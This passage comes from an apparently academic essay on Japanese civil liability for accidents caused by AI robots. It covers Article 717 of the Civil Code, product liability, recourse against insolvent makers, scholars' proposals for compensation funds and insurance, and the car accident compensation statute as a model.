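The factory can then seek recourse from the arm's maker. It has to prove that the maker was responsible for the cause, for example through negligence or by delivering a defective product. If it succeeds and nobody else was at fault, it recovers everything. Murata and Ohsawa explain that when several parties are liable for the same harm, each owes the victim the whole sum, and the judge divides it between them by the gravity of their fault or their contribution to the harm. If the factory had also ignored a worn gate switch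 and its share was 20%, it would recover ¥24 million and bear ¥6 million.

The visitor might prefer to sue the maker directly under the Product Liability Act. Murata and Ohsawa consider that Act inapplicable to an AI system built into immovable property, which could rule out such a claim for the robots that Article 717 covers. The better answer is that the Act still applies because the arm was movable when the maker delivered it, even if it was later bolted down, but a maker would certainly argue otherwise.

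Now suppose a leasing company owns the arm. The factory is only the possessor, and if the defect is a hidden bug, it has a fair chance of proving that it took the necessary care. If it succeeds, the leasing company must pay the ¥30 million, even though it may never have seen the arm. A court could call the leasing company an indirect possessor, as courts have done with landlords, but its own care would still not excuse it as owner. The lease may require the factory to reimburse the leasing company, but that would not affect the visitor's claim.

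| Owner of the arm | Pays the visitor | Bears the loss if recourse succeeds | Bears the loss if recourse fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Factory | Maker | Factory |
| Leasing company, and the factory proves care | Leasing company | Maker | Leasing company |
| Leasing company, and the factory cannot prove care | Factory | Maker and factory, in shares | Factory |

If the maker is insolvent, whoever paid the visitor can recover from it only what the insolvency proceedings pay out. At a payout of 5%, that party gets back ¥1.5 million of the ¥30 million and loses ¥28.5 million. Other liable parties may have to share the loss. Suppose the maker's share of liability is 60% and the factory and the firm that installed the arm have 20% each. The two solvent companies split the maker's ¥18 million, so each bears ¥15 million instead of ¥6 million. The visitor is paid in full either way, whereas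 under Article 709 she could have been left with only a claim against a bankrupt maker.

### Why the loss may never reach the maker

Experience with cars suggests that recourse often fails even when the maker is solvent. According to Murata and Ohsawa, an owner or insurer who has compensated a road accident victim can in principle recover the money from the manufacturer, but almost nobody does, because defects are hard to prove. They expect self-driving cars to make this problem worse. In 2018 a working group of Japan's transport ministry proposed making recourse easier, but how to do so is still unclear. The group had also considered having makers or sellers help fund the insurance, but the idea did not win support.

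平野 points out in *AI ネットワークと製造物責任* that a manufacturer held liable for a product may also be unable to recover from the company that supplied its AI, because the system is too opaque for the manufacturer to prove that the AI caused the harm. 栗田 (2020) adds, in lecture slides on self-driving cars, that passing losses along in this way works only if everyone involved has enough money and the costs of claiming are low.

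### The same bug in a warehouse cart

Under the METI guide, the user of the warehouse cart does not breach its duty of safety when a hidden bug causes the accident. An injured worker can therefore claim from the maker but not from the company that owns and runs the cart, whereas the factory that owned the fixed arm had to pay.

Automation can even leave the worker with fewer people to sue. The guide's provisional English version, METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), cites forklift cases from 2006, 2013 and 2016 as examples of the usual approach, in which courts find the driver negligent and hold the employer liable for the driver. The cart has no driver, so there is no driver's negligence for the employer to be liable for. Workers' accident insurance still covers certain losses, such as medical expenses, but it does not cover visitors.

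Other rules in the Civil Code would produce different results. Under the animal-keeper rule, the company would not be liable if it had managed the cart properly, and liability would not pass to the owner. Under the employer rule, the company would almost always pay, but a court would first have to find that the cart itself had been negligent. Murata and Ohsawa see no conceptual obstacle to such a finding, because most Japanese lawyers no longer define negligence as a state of mind.

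栗田 reports that in 2020 Yoshiyuki Hashimoto compared a self-driving car to a company car that an employee drives on business, with the AI in the employee's place. 栗田 objects that an owner can choose and supervise a driver but not a driving system. An owner can also use an ordinary car without lending it to anyone, whereas a fully self-driving car is useless unless the system drives it. If the system counted as a driver whom the owner had authorised, the owner might be liable even after a thief took the car.

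### What Japanese writers propose

Three claims are easy to confuse: that Article 717 already covers some robots, that courts should apply it by analogy to others, and that the legislature should enact a similar rule.

Murata and Ohsawa support the claim about existing law. Their example is an AI system that distributes water on a large farm, misreads its soil-moisture sensors and floods several fields. They consider the system a structure on land because it is artificially attached to the ground, and are unsure only whether it was defective. The farmers whose fields were flooded seem to have benefited from the system too, so a court might have to weigh its usefulness against its risks, as with the side effects of a medicine.

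Other writers say less. *アシモフの原則の終焉* (夏井, 2017) lists Article 717 in a footnote, among provisions on structures whose application to robots would need to be examined. *ケアロボットのもたらす法的問題点とその検討* (辻上, 安原 and colleagues, 2019) assigns accidents that arise from installing a care robot to general tort law.

Applying Article 717 to mobile robots by analogy is the weakest of the three routes, and none of these writers argues for it. Japanese courts do use analogy in tort law. They have long applied Article 416, which limits damages for breach of contract, to tort cases, although Murata and Ohsawa report strong criticism of the practice. But that analogy filled a gap, because the tort chapter has no such limit. Article 709 and the Product Liability Act already cover a defective cart, and a court would also have to explain why the words "on land" in Article 717 should not matter.

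New legislation attracts more interest, but most of the proposals do not follow Article 717. Murata and Ohsawa report that some authors favour strict liability for the use of machines in general, because the machine's danger causes the harm whether or not it contains AI. Murata and Ohsawa themselves do not think a new regime is indispensable. Sugawa (2018) suggests expanding no-fault liability for damage caused by decisions guided by a computer program, such as those of a robot car. The study-group member's idea of strict liability only where there is a defect is closer to Article 717.

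栗田 would rather have makers pay into a compensation fund, modelled on Japan's schemes for drug side effects and birth injuries. It would cover accidents that happen while an automated driving system is in control, perhaps only minor ones of a standard type. The reasoning is that some accidents are statistically unavoidable and that those who benefit from the technology should share the cost. 伊藤, in *人工知能の民事責任について*, proposes state-run insurance. Approved products would carry an "AIS" (Artificial Intelligence Safety) mark, and anyone they injured would receive compensation without having to prove fault. 伊藤 wants to avoid a market full of dangerous products, but also liability so heavy that it discourages development.

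夏井 comes closest to the result an extension would produce, but relies on general tort law. On this view, the owner or manager of a fully autonomous robot is liable for everything it does, unless they have confined it to a set area and managed it properly there. Someone who lets a cleaning robot loose on a public road has in effect accepted whatever happens. This rule would not cover a well-managed cart inside a warehouse, so it would not help the worker in METI's example.

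### The argument for extension and its weak points

The argument assumes that fixed and mobile robots pose similar dangers. This holds for METI's cart, which carries about 580 joules of kinetic energy when fully loaded and at top speed, more than three times that of a three-kilogram roof tile after a six-metre fall. But mobile robots also include lightweight vacuum cleaners. A rule covering every mobile robot would be far too broad if it were based on danger alone, although the requirement of a defect would exclude many trivial claims.

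The next premise is that the users of both kinds of robot control them and profit from them. The claim about profit is hard to dispute, but the claim about control is weaker, because the maker controls the updates and the owner may have neither the skill nor the contractual right to inspect them. 栗田 raises this objection for cars. If a driving system has a flaw, every car with that system carries the same risk, so 栗田 asks why strict liability should fall on the person who happened to own the one that crashed.

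One reply is that Article 717 already makes a landlord liable when the builder used a bad batch of anchors, and that a robot's owner also decides whether to use it, where it runs and how many people are around it. This is a good answer for a factory that operates its own robots, but much less convincing for a leasing company, which controls none of those things, or for a household. Also, a maker can correct a software bug in every robot at once, whereas replacing the anchors in one building does nothing for the next. This is a reason to make the maker bear the cost.

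If both premises hold, it seems to follow that who pays should not depend on whether the robot is bolted down. That is fair to the victim, whose injury is the same either way. But the argument leaves out the practical uses of attachment. A building stays where it is, and a victim can look up its registered owner, while a delivery robot may cross a city and change hands without any record in a public register.

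The final objection is that strict liability may deter businesses from buying robots. Insurance could partly solve this problem. Suppose one arm in a thousand causes a ¥30 million accident each year. The expected cost is ¥30,000 per arm per year, plus the insurer's expenses, and a leasing company could add that to the rent. This should not deter a business that has good use for the arm. But the real figures are unknown, and insurers may hesitate to offer cover when they cannot predict how courts will rule.

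### Who should have a reason to take care

Liability rules can prevent accidents as well as compensate for them. 森田 (2017), in *AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方*, asks which rule would give everyone involved a reason to prevent accidents. If only one party can prevent them, strict liability for that party works well, because that party then bears the full cost of its decisions. In AI accidents, however, several parties can usually take precautions. A developer may train a system on poor data, a manufacturer may build it badly into a machine, and a user may misuse it. The developer may also fail to tell the manufacturer about the system's limits, and the manufacturer may fail to tell the user. If any one of them bears plain strict liability, the others have no reason to take care.

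森田 therefore prefers either fault liability or strict liability with a defence based on another party's carelessness. Under either rule, someone has to bear the loss when everyone has been careful, and only that party has a reason to limit how many robots it makes or how often it runs them. 森田 thinks this will often be a reason to place the loss on manufacturers or users. Courts will also find it easier to judge whether a user followed instructions than whether a developer did enough testing. This favours examining the user's care first, and holding the developer or manufacturer liable if the user was careful. For self-driving cars, 森田 would leave the remaining loss with large car makers, which can bear it more easily than individual owners.

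This analysis exposes a weakness in extending Article 717, although it does not discuss the article. The possessor has a reason to take care because care is a defence, but the maker has one only if whoever compensates the victim can recover the money from it. In the example above, suppose that the maker could remove the bug for ¥10,000 per arm per year, and that victims always claim from the owner. If owners always recovered their losses from the maker, it would face an expected bill of ¥30,000 and would fix the bug. If they recovered only one time in ten, the bill would be ¥3,000, and leaving the bug alone would be cheaper. A maker with few assets has even less reason to act, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

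Prices could supply the missing incentive if buyers paid less for robots with a bad record. A single factory will rarely have enough accidents to judge a model's safety, but an insurer or a large leasing company might, and could then charge more for models with a bad record. 森田 assumes in the main analysis that parties can prove what caused an accident, but accepts that where they cannot, the law may have to reverse the burden of proof or regulate safety directly. 森田 also warns that people tend to buy too little insurance, so it may have to be compulsory.

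### A closer model for machines that move

Japan's 1955 statute on compensation for car accidents already provides a liability rule for dangerous machines that move. Whoever operates a car for their own benefit is liable for death or injury that the car causes. To avoid liability, they must prove that they and the driver took care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no structural defect or malfunction. This is better for victims than Article 717 because victims do not have to prove a defect. Compulsory insurance backs the operator's liability and makes payment quick.

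A legislature that wanted to protect people from mobile robots would do better to start from the car statute than to delete "on land" from Article 717. It could limit the rule to robots above a certain weight or speed, require insurance, and make the business that runs the robot liable instead of a leasing company that merely holds title. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who only enters a destination still controls a self-driving car under the car statute, but a business that plans a robot's routes and working hours is easier to treat as an operator.

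The loss would still tend to stay with the operator's insurer, as it does with cars. As a remedy, 栗田 mentions also making manufacturers liable and requiring them to insure once fully self-driving cars are common. This would suit the present transitional period badly, because levels of automation vary and there are still few users. It might also make the insurance pointless, since a handful of large manufacturers would spread the risk very little.
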